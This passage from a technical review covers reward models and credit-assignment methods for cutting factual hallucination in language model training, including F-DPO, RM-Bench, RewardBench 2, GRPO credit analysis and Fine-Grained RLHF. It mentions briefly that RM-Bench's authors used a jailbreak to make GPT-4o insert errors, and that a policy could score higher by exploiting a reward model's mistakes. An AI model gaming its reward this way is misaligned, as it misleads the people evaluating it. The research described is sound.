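Here m measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. In ordinary DPO, λ is 0, and a pair has less and less effect on training once m is clearly positive. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, so these 20,000 pairs keep affecting training strongly until m approaches 100.

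They tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the five models on which they also tested swapping labels without the extra weight. Each percentage is the share of answers that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with swapped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
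| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in four of these models, and in five of all seven. Swapping the labels lowered the rate below ordinary DPO's in every case, which suggests that some of the harm came from the labels. For most models, the extra weight helped more than the swap. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO on all seven models, although the smallest Gemma model's rate was still higher than at the start (11.6% against 9.8%).

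GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so the policies may partly have learned its preferences. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.8 on a sample of answers. However, its factuality scores reflected more than accuracy. In one published example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption, because the answer promoted illegal acts, and a 9 to a version that refused. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from more refusals rather than fewer false claims.

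F-DPO's results on other data were mixed. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its multiple-choice version can be scored without a judge. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the single-answer measure from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. On the 805 general prompts of AlpacaEval, F-DPO reduced the hallucination rate for four models and increased it for three. Most of these rates were already below 5%, which left little room for improvement.

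The correction also works only at the level of whole answers. An answer with one wrong date and an answer with ten made-up claims both count as hallucinated, so the pair keeps its original preference label, even if annotators chose the answer with ten made-up claims. The dataset has 10,000 pairs in which both answers are hallucinated.

### Style against substance in reward models

Researchers can also test a reward model directly by planting errors in correct answers. For the chat portion of Liu, Yao and colleagues' *RM-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o wrote correct answers to factual prompts. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to make it insert factual errors into those answers. Human annotators checked that each original was correct and each altered version was wrong. The paper reports that 183 items passed this check, though its table of statistics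 lists 129.

In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a sentence that correctly described Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead, as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, the correct sentence would beat the short false one 50.2% of the time and lose to the longer one 54% of the time.

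RM-Bench measures this effect. Each correct and each false answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. A reward model compares every correct version with every false one, making nine comparisons per item. In the "normal" comparisons the styles match. In the "easy" ones the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the false answer does. The table covers all four parts of the benchmark (chat, mathematics, code and safety), and guessing would score 50%.

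| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024, but it did worse than guessing when the false answer looked better, as did 13 of the top 20 models. Mathematics and code account for much of this weakness. On these hard comparisons, the Skywork model scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. On chat, where the planted errors are factual, it averaged 69.5% over all nine comparisons. SOLAR, by contrast, did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, and it had the highest chat score in the top 20, 78.6%.

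Matching styles doesn't fully remove length as a clue. In the chat items, the detailed false answers averaged 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a reward model that favors length would make mistakes even in the normal comparisons.

### Natural errors are harder than planted ones

An error that a model was told to make may be easier to detect than one it makes unprompted. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds in its factuality test. Nine language models answered prompts from real chatbot users, sometimes normally and sometimes with an instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Each test item combines one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones, and the reward model has to score the accurate one highest, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

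As a second check, Malik and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet identify the most accurate answer in each item, and they discarded the items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30% of the total. They report using 213 items with natural errors and 269 with deliberate ones, which makes 482, but their overview table gives a total of 475.

Reward models did worst when all the false answers contained natural errors. Malik and colleagues conclude that reward models are good at recognizing errors that a model made on instruction. They did not test why. One plausible reason is that a model inserting errors on request has to depart from what it would normally write, and the result can sound odd or contradict the rest of the answer. One false answer about cricket, for instance, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another plausible reason is that a natural error was likely enough for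 a language model to write it unprompted, so a reward model built from a similar language model may well treat it as likely too.

Unreliable labels could also make the natural items look harder. If GPT-4o and Claude make the same factual error, the test would penalize a reward model for being right. Malik and colleagues spot-checked examples but do not report that either judge used evidence. The filter also leaves out errors that only one judge flagged, so the test probably contains too few of the subtlest errors.

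The best factuality score in the 2025 results was 87.2%, from LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM judge (a language model that rates or compares answers). Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller reward model, scored 84.6%. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also used as judges, scored 82.7% and 75.5%. These results predate the models of 2026, but they show that a small reward model can rank whole answers by accuracy about as well as much larger judges.

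Malik and colleagues also trained their own Bradley-Terry reward models, using the same starting models with either the Skywork data or the Tulu data, which has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. Across five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Tulu versions scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factuality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, scored 75.4% when trained on Tulu and 62.5% when trained on Skywork. The reward format was the same, so the difference came from the data. Chaduvula and colleagues also used the Skywork pairs, and corrected labels in them that favored false answers.

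The comparison is imperfect because the Tulu set is more than three times as large, and because GPT-4o labeled both its pairs and the test answers, so a reward model trained on it could gain points by copying GPT-4o's mistakes. Model size also made a difference. With both datasets combined, the version based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.3% and the 8B version scored 74.3%. A standard reward model cannot use a search engine, so it can recognize a wrong date only from its training or from clues in the text.

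### Reward models for legal answers

If a reward model is given a source text, it doesn't need memorized facts, because it judges whether an answer is consistent with the text rather than whether it is true. Franzone, Noël and colleagues trained reward models for this task in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026). They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with ten passages, which either included the relevant one or left it out. Four language models wrote answers, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled them.

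Those labels determined which answer in a pair was better. If the relevant passage was missing, refusing to answer ranked above attempting to. If the passage was present, the comparison was decided by the first of these criteria on which the two answers differed: attempting an answer, staying within the passages, reaching the correct conclusion and including the necessary qualifications. This produced 1,220 pairs, 940 of them for training.

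The reward model here is a language model trained with DPO, and it scores an answer by the log probability it assigns to the text. On the legal test, this score is averaged per token, so each answer still gets a single number. The accuracy of Ministral-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 59.3% to 84.9% with training on legal and general pairs.

Most of that gain appeared only after the researchers balanced the lengths of the answers. In the original pairs, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers they were paired with about 100, so the two could often be told apart by length. Training on the original legal pairs together with the general ones reached only 66.0%. The researchers then had Ministral-8B rewrite the short answers at greater length, and training on the new pairs produced the 84.9%. They rewrote the test pairs in the same way, so the trained model may have learned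 to recognize rewritten text as well as answer quality.

ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark without rewritten answers, gives a more conservative estimate. Ministral-8B's accuracy on it rose from 56.8% to an average of 72.0% over three training runs. In the best run, accuracy rose from 30% to 78% on questions that the source couldn't answer. On pairs that tested factual consistency, it rose from 74% to 80% for question answering and stayed at 56.8% for summaries. The model therefore learned when to decline much better than it learned to spot unsupported statements. Only 12 of the legal test's 156 pairs depend on factual consistency, too few to settle the matter.

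Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 pairs that the best model still got wrong on the general benchmark. In 55% of them, the model preferred a short answer to a more complete one, partly because the benchmark adds up the log probabilities of all tokens, so every extra token lowers the total. Another 28% were pairs of long answers in which the model preferred the one that departed from the source. The unfaithful answer was often fluent and closely followed the source's structure, and the scores were nearly equal. In the remaining 17%, a second difference between the answers, such as length, interfered with testing the intended quality.

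A test on US housing law shows that a score can depend very little on content. Franzone and colleagues gave Ministral-8B 500 yes-or-no questions, each with the relevant statute. Before training, the model scored "Yes" higher almost every time, so it was right on every question whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of those whose answer was no. Its overall accuracy of 54.2% did not reveal this. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions.

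### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

All of these benchmarks test whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, which it can do without identifying a false claim. Its scores might instead depend on whether an answer has the style of a more careful writer or sounds odd. RewardBench 2 only checks whether the accurate answer ranks first, so even a perfect score would not show that the model could locate the wrong sentence or distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with five.

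Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. The correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 0.01 points higher than its false counterpart, which counts as a success in RM-Bench, but such a gap would hardly matter in reinforcement learning. If GRPO sampled the three sentences as a group, their average score would be 4.54. The two short sentences would have advantages of −0.06 and −0.07, and the long false one would have an advantage of 0.12, so training would reinforce the long false one.

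How well benchmark scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, and factuality had the strongest correlation of the benchmark's six parts. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Nine of the reward models all produced policies that averaged about 60, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, produced a policy that averaged only 54.5. It was based on a different language model from the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch sharply reduces the benefit of training.

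RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the performance of trained policies, based on four reward models and tasks in mathematics, code and safety. Neither experiment checked the trained policies' long answers claim by claim.

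## What happens in training when every claim in an answer shares one score?

Even if the reward accounted for every false claim, the policy would still receive only one number per answer. Training uses that number to compute an update for each token, so whether it makes a false claim more or less likely depends partly on the other claims in the answer.

### One advantage for every token

The policy gradient is the change in a policy's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. For one sampled answer, the estimate is:

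update = Σₜ Aₜ × ∇ log π(tokenₜ | text so far)

The term ∇ log π is the parameter change that makes a token more likely, and Aₜ is that token's advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from this formula. A token's advantage depends on the reward still to come. The only reward arrives at the end of the answer, so the reward still to come is the final score r at every token, and every token's advantage in GRPO is r minus the group average. GRPO usually also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, but the calculations below omit that step.

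PPO can give tokens different advantages because its value model might predict a lower reward after a false claim. However, Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that such a model is notoriously hard to train for long texts.

Suppose each answer to a prompt contains ten claims, 60% of the claims are true on average, and the reward is the number of true claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 9 against an average of 6, so its advantage is +3. Training makes all its tokens more likely, including those of the false claim. An answer with four true claims has an advantage of −2, so training makes its true claims less likely along with its false ones. In a pilot test on reasoning texts, *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that answers often mix true and false claims and that shared credit often has the wrong sign for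 an individual claim.

Training also loses information when answers tie. If each of eight answers has one false claim, a different one each time, all eight have the same score and an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from any of the errors.

### Why the wrong updates mostly cancel

Reinforcing a false claim once does little harm if training suppresses the claim more often than it reinforces it. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of which is the year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The policy writes 1911, the correct year, 60% of the time and 1921 otherwise. Each of the other nine claims is true 60% of the time, whichever year the policy writes.

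| Year in the answer | Points from the year | Average points from the other nine claims | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 1 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| 1921 | 0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

If the year had its own score, the average would be 0.6 and the advantages would again be +0.4 for 1911 and −0.6 for 1921. With one shared score, an answer with 1921 still gets a positive advantage 23% of the time, when at least seven of the other nine claims are true. Over many samples, though, the policy becomes more likely to write 1911.

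The same holds for any number of independent claims. Let x₁ to x_K be the scores of the K claims, and let g_k be the gradient for the tokens of claim k. The expected update for that claim is:

E[(x₁ + … + x_K) g_k] = E[x_k g_k] + Σ_{j≠k} E[x_j] E[g_k] = E[x_k g_k]

The other claims contribute nothing on average because E[g_k] is zero. Probabilities add up to one, so making some wordings more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Mishra and colleagues use the same fact to show that subtracting a baseline, such as an average score, adds no bias.

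When every claim in an answer shares one score, the other claims add noise to the training signal for each claim. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) uses the same reasoning to reduce noise by removing the influence of other parts of an action from the reward. In *Factored Policy Gradients*, Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021) prove that dropping parts of the reward that an action cannot influence leaves the expected update unchanged. They write that those parts "do not contribute to learning, but do contribute towards variance".

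### What the noise costs with 30 claims

The score of a claim that is true 60% of the time has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variances of independent claims add up, so the total score of an answer with 30 such claims has a variance of 7.2, of which 6.96 comes from the 29 claims other than the one being considered. Averaging over n answers divides the variance by n, so it takes 30 times as many answers to estimate the average total score as precisely as the average score of one claim.

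A more useful measure for training is how often the update moves a claim in the right direction. If the claim has its own score, this happens in any group that includes both a true and a false version of it. With a shared score, answers with the true version score one point higher on average, but the total from the other 29 claims has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. By a normal approximation, a group of eight answers moves the claim in the right direction only about two-thirds of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 80 answers, or roughly 2.7 × (K − 1), where K is the number of claims per answer. With ten claims, it takes about 24.

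These figures are less discouraging than they look, because the same 80 answers can be used for all 30 claims at once and errors average out over successive updates. Mishra and colleagues found that larger groups learned faster on grade-school mathematics, as one would expect from this reasoning. But a claim that appears in only a few answers needs more samples, and real claims are not independent or equally uncertain. Zhang warns that the variance is not a fixed multiple of an answer's length, because it also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different tokens are correlated.

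Noise may also limit how good the final policy becomes. When Spooner and colleagues trained policies to control traffic lights, the policies learned faster and performed better in the end if each light was rewarded only for traffic on adjoining streets rather than across the whole network. On a larger network, performance fell steadily as they added rewards from more distant junctions. They suggest that, with a fixed learning rate, noisy updates keep a policy moving around the best solution without settling on it.

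### When more samples do not help

The cancellation happens only if the reward is a sum of separate scores and the claims do not affect one another. Later claims can cause bias, but earlier ones do not, because they are already in the text when the policy chooses the next claim. Suppose an answer about an obscure composer falsely names Brahms as his teacher, then continues with well-known facts about Brahms. If this raises the accuracy of the other nine claims from 60% to 80%, answers with the false claim average 7.2 true claims, while answers that name the right teacher average 6.4. Training will therefore reinforce the false claim, however many samples it uses.

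This update is correct if the policy should produce as many true claims as possible, and biased only if the aim is to make each claim true. But scoring each claim entirely by itself ignores how claims affect each other, so an early mistake that causes five later ones would be penalized no more than a harmless one. Spooner and colleagues warn that ignoring a real influence introduces bias, although a small bias can be worth accepting for a large reduction in noise.

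Rewarding factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, causes a different bias. When the number of claims varies, a claim's effect on the score depends on the rest of the answer. Take a claim with an 80% chance of being true. Adding it to an answer with six true claims out of ten raises the expected precision from 0.600 to 0.618, but adding it to an answer with nine out of ten lowers it from 0.900 to 0.891. In the second case, training would discourage a claim that is probably true, which is one way that precision rewards can shorten answers.

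*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines a ratio with two other terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number, and λ and μ are weights. The logarithm encourages detail, but it makes a true claim's value depend on how many other supported claims there are. The second supported claim adds 0.41 to the logarithm, and the thirtieth adds 0.03. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a sum instead. Every claim carries a fixed penalty ε, so a correct claim adds 1 − ε and an incorrect one subtracts ε. As long as the answer meets certain constraints, a claim's value doesn't depend on the other claims, so the noise calculation applies more directly.

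Errors that the judge consistently misses do more damage than random mistakes. If the judge accepts both 1911 and 1921, the two years earn the same point and training does not favor the correct one. If it also favors a confident style that often accompanies the wrong year, training will reinforce the error. By contrast, if the judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the correct year's average lead only falls from 1 point to 0.8. Scoring claims separately would remove the noise from other claims, but it would not correct a verdict that is always wrong.

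### Is feedback on whole answers enough in theory?

Noise from shared scores seems to favor feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Their method starts with a fixed set of examples that have only total rewards. It fits a model of the step rewards so that their sums match the totals, then uses the model to fill in the missing step rewards. Apart from constants, the resulting error in a policy's estimated reward is at most:

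H^(3/2) × √(C × log|R| / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of examples, and |R| is the number of candidate reward models (the formula omits a small term for the chance that the bound fails). C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data did.

Totals are enough if the data combine the same claim with many different ones. A model could match one total while scoring one claim a point too high and another a point too low, but those mistakes will produce wrong totals in other combinations. The proof relies on the similar idea that many different paths lead to the same situation, so errors before and after it cannot always cancel.

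The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that C is finite. Even then, the polynomial factors can be large. For a fixed error, the bound on the number of examples grows with H³, which is 27,000 if each of 30 claims counts as a step. This bound covers the worst case, so training may need fewer examples. Jia and colleagues leave removing such factors to further research. They extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons, where the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. Adding one point to that range raises the number of comparisons the bound requires more than fiftyfold.

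Coverage is a bigger obstacle for language models. Each new token becomes part of the context, so a "situation" is the entire text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then "essentially reduces to" coverage of whole answers. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 30 claims, the ratio is 2 for one claim but 2³⁰, more than a billion, for the whole answer. Guarantees for step rewards also depend on coverage, so the theorem doesn't show that step feedback would avoid this problem. The bound therefore guarantees little about long answers with either kind of feedback.

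This theorem assumes a fixed dataset, but a policy in RLHF writes new answers as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for that setting, again with a factor of H³. They also show that learning from total rewards is much less efficient on some problems. They construct two-step problems whose reward has d parameters, where learning from totals takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, while learning from step rewards takes about d² attempts for a given accuracy.

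### Ways to assign credit more precisely

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. It classifies methods by the unit that receives credit (a token, a segment, a step or turn, or one of several cooperating agents) and by how they calculate it:

| Approach | How it calculates credit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | completes the answer several times from an intermediate point and averages the rewards | many extra completions |
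| Temporal difference | trains a model to predict the final reward and tracks how the prediction changes | prediction errors bias the credit |
| Language model as critic | asks a language model to assess each step | the model may overrate its own steps |
| Game-theoretic | averages the effect of adding a segment to different combinations of the others | 30 segments have over a billion combinations |
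| Information-theoretic | measures how much a step raises the estimated chance of success | needs a reliable estimate at each step |

The choice of step reward matters as well as the method of estimating it. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of a step, meaning how much it improves on the expected final reward, can safely serve as the step reward. Using the expected final reward itself can produce a worse policy.

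Some methods need little new feedback. RED, which Zhang's survey covers, fits a simple regression to an existing reward model's hidden states to estimate how much each token contributes to the score. But it can't detect errors that the reward model never learned to penalize.

Most of these approaches have no separate verdict on each part, so they infer each part's credit from a final result. Credit is easier to assign to factual claims, because a verifier can check them one by one. The remaining task is to match each verdict to the tokens that express the claim, as Xie and colleagues do.

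An experiment on mathematics problems gives some idea of how much better credit can help. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, masked each token of a solution in turn and measured how much the model's probabilities for the final answer changed. They then increased the advantage of influential tokens and reduced that of the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the average benchmark scores were:

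| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2 |
| GRPO with a shared advantage | 51.3 |
| GRPO with random token weights | 51.1 |
| GRPO with weights based on influence | 53.7 |

The shared advantage produced a gain of 6.1 points, and more precise credit added another 2.4. Random weights made almost no difference, which fits the view that misplaced credit acts mostly as noise. But a mathematics problem has one final answer, and its steps matter because they lead to that answer. In a biography, a wrong date is an error even if nothing else depends on it, so the benefit of more precise credit could be quite different.

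## Does it help to reward each sentence or claim separately?

Giving each part of an answer its own reward should remove much of the noise from sharing one score. Researchers have tested this since 2023, first with labels from annotators and later with automatic verifiers. Most of their experiments also changed the reward in other ways, so a higher final score doesn't necessarily mean that rewarding each part separately helped.

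### Fine-Grained RLHF

Much of the later work builds on Fine-Grained RLHF. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a small language model, to answer ambiguous questions from passages supplied with each question. They counted a statement as a factual error if the passages contradicted it or did not support it, so the experiment measured consistency with the passages rather than whether the statements were true.

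Annotators marked three kinds of error in the model's answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore chose a unit for each kind of error and trained a separate reward model for it:

| Kind of error | Unit | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
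| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | whole answer | continuous | 0.3 |

The reward for token t combines all three:

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log(π(tokenₜ) / π₀(tokenₜ))

Rₖ(x, y, j) is reward model k's score for the j-th unit of answer y to question x, and wₖ is that model's weight. The term 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) equals 1 at the last token of the unit and 0 at every other token. The final term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

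In the paper's illustration, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence wrongly says that it takes longer, and its second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the error, for a total of −0.2. The second gets 0.8, and the answer as a whole gets another 0.3. An ordinary reward model gives the whole text a single score, here −0.35.

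PPO receives the reward for each sentence at that sentence's last token, but the reward also affects earlier tokens because a token's advantage includes later rewards, with less weight on more distant ones. Part of the penalty for a false third sentence therefore reaches the first two sentences but not the fourth, whereas a single reward at the end of the answer affects every token.

Annotators gave detailed feedback on answers to about 2,800 questions. For comparison, the same annotators compared pairs from four answers to each question, and Wu and colleagues trained a standard reward model on those choices. Detailed feedback and preference labeling each took about six minutes per question. The table gives the automatic scores on the test set.

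| Policy | Relevance | Factual consistency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| RLHF with preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The figures for relevance and factual consistency are the share of units that the corresponding reward model labeled free of errors. The same reward models trained the fine-grained policy, which gives that policy an advantage in the comparison. The factual reward model agreed with annotators on only 77.8% of sentences, so a policy could score higher by exploiting that model's mistakes.

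In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, annotators also found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers than in the preference-trained policy's. They judged the fine-grained policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. For overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained policy in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That is 61 wins against 49, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost 30% of the time.

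### Separating the unit from the labels

Fine-Grained RLHF differed from its baseline in the unit of feedback, the number of dimensions and the content of the labels. The dimensions alone could explain the difference in factual scores. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 without changing the units of feedback, the factual score rose from 0.760 to 0.860 and the answers became almost 50% longer. That increase in score is nearly three times the 0.035 gap between Fine-Grained RLHF and preference RLHF. With the heaviest weight on relevance, the fine-grained policy had a lower factual score than the preference-trained one.

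The labels also differed in quality. The preference reward model predicted annotators' choices only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model reached 70.9%. Both models score whole answers and learn from comparisons, so a smaller unit cannot explain the difference. Asking annotators a narrower question seems to have made their choices easier to predict.

A second experiment isolates the unit much better, although it concerns toxic language and not facts. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that often lead to toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. One policy received a single reward at the end:

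reward for the text = 1 − toxicity(whole text)

The other received a reward after each sentence:

reward for sentence j = toxicity(text before sentence j) − toxicity(text through sentence j)

The sentence rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text, because the intermediate terms cancel. The two policies therefore had the same total reward, apart from a constant, and differed only in when they received it. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent by an automatic measure. These results are averages over three runs, and the same detector graded both policies.

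The toxicity result is good evidence that the timing of a reward can matter by itself. Changing the timing may do less to reduce factual errors, because a detector can identify an insult from the words alone but can't identify a wrong date without evidence.

### Replacing annotators with verifiers

Annotators are too slow to check every answer that a policy writes during training, so later methods use automatic verifiers. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FoRAG*, trained Llama 2 7B to write long answers from retrieved web pages. In their framework, an automatic evaluator can check a whole answer, a sentence or a claim, and the reward model can score a different unit from the one checked. Splitting sentences into claims loses track of which words expressed each claim, so the framework combines the claim scores into one score per sentence and rewards the sentence as a whole.

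The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged consistent with the retrieved pages.

| Unit checked | Unit rewarded | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 65.8% | 79.8% |
| Answer | answer | 75.6% | 84.9% |
| Sentence | sentence | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Claim | sentence | 82.2% | 89.0% |

Rewarding each sentence instead of the whole answer made 20 more of the 398 Chinese answers consistent, and 8 more of the 272 English ones. Checking the claims within each sentence added only 6 more in Chinese and 3 more in English. Average answer length barely differed between the trained versions, so the gains did not come from writing less. GPT-4's verdicts on whole answers matched a human annotator's 77.0% of the time, while two human annotators matched each other 69.5% of the time.

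This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the reward models also learned from different labels. The sentence-level reward model had many labels per answer instead of one, so it may simply have been more accurate.

Cai and colleagues also tried reward models that score every token, fitted so that the token scores combine to match the available labels. These did worse than the ordinary versions for all three units of checking. With claim-level checks, for example, consistency on the Chinese questions was 78.6% with token scores and 82.2% without them. The researchers suspect overfitting. No evaluator had judged the individual tokens, so each token's contribution had to be inferred. The best version, which uses claim-level checks, took 67.7% more training time than RLHF with a single reward.

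#### Mapping verdicts back to tokens

A method called RLFH does send each claim's reward to the place where the claim appears. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, use the policy as its own judge:

1. The policy writes an answer, splits it into sentences and extracts the claims in each.
2. It retrieves Wikipedia passages and assigns each claim one of five labels, from "correct" to "wrong", with separate labels for hedged and vague claims.
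3. It rates how informative each claim is from 1 to 5.
4. A text-matching algorithm finds the words in the answer that correspond to each claim.
5. The claim's reward goes to the last of the matching tokens, and PPO updates the policy.

Each correct claim receives a positive reward, and each false or unverifiable claim receives a negative one, with more weight on informative claims. Each sentence also receives a reward for its total informativeness. Without this second reward, the policy could avoid penalties by refusing to answer or by writing very little.

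Wen and colleagues compared three units of feedback. The sentence version gave feedback at the end of each sentence, while the answer version combined all of it into one value. Because the underlying checks were the same, this comparison tests the effect of the unit better than FoRAG does. The scores are average factual precision over two sets of questions and one set of biographies.

| Unit of reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
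|---|---|---|
| None (before RLFH) | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Answer | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| Sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| Claim | 0.668 | 0.686 |

The paper highlights the full rise, from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen and from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama, but part of that rise also occurred with a single reward per answer. Rewarding each claim instead of the whole answer added 0.017 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama.

Some of Qwen's gain came from answering fewer prompts and stating fewer facts. Before training, it responded to 73.1% of the biography prompts, and its biographies averaged 20.9 correct facts and 23.1 incorrect ones. With a reward for the whole answer, it responded to 65.4%, with 20.2 correct and 20.0 incorrect facts. With a reward for each claim, it responded to 59.3%, with 17.5 correct and 15.5 incorrect. Errors fell faster than correct facts, but users were also less likely to get a biography.

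Llama's results are more encouraging on the HotpotQA questions, which were the source of the training prompts. With the answer reward, its answers averaged 3.6 correct facts and 1.4 incorrect ones. With claim rewards, they averaged 6.2 correct and 2.1 incorrect, so the answers were more detailed and had slightly higher precision.

The choice of judge affected the results about as much as the choice of unit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded Qwen's claims separately but used DeepSeek-V2-Lite to judge them, the final score was 0.643. Qwen reached 0.651 with one reward per answer and its own verdicts, so rewarding claims separately did not make up for DeepSeek's worse verdicts.

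#### Sentence-level training without reinforcement learning

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, apply the same idea to KTO, a relative of DPO. KTO needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers. This makes it easy to adapt to sentences, because a sentence rarely has a natural counterpart that answers the same question in the same context. Huang and Chen treat each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it:

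total loss = KTO loss on answers + 2 × KTO loss on sentences

A sentence is good only if a verifier finds support for all its claims. An answer is good if its F1@100 score, which combines precision with the number of claims, is above 0.75.

They tested the sentence loss in a single round of training on Gemma 2B:

| Training | F1@100 | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 61.7 | 77.4 |
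| Answer loss only | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| Answer and sentence losses | 77.1 | 78.4 |

With the answer loss alone, the model wrote more but became less precise. Adding the sentence loss restored its precision and raised F1 by another four points. However, the answer labels favor long answers, while the sentence labels measure only precision, so adding the sentence loss changed both the quality being rewarded and the length of text being scored. A precision label for the whole answer might have had a similar effect.

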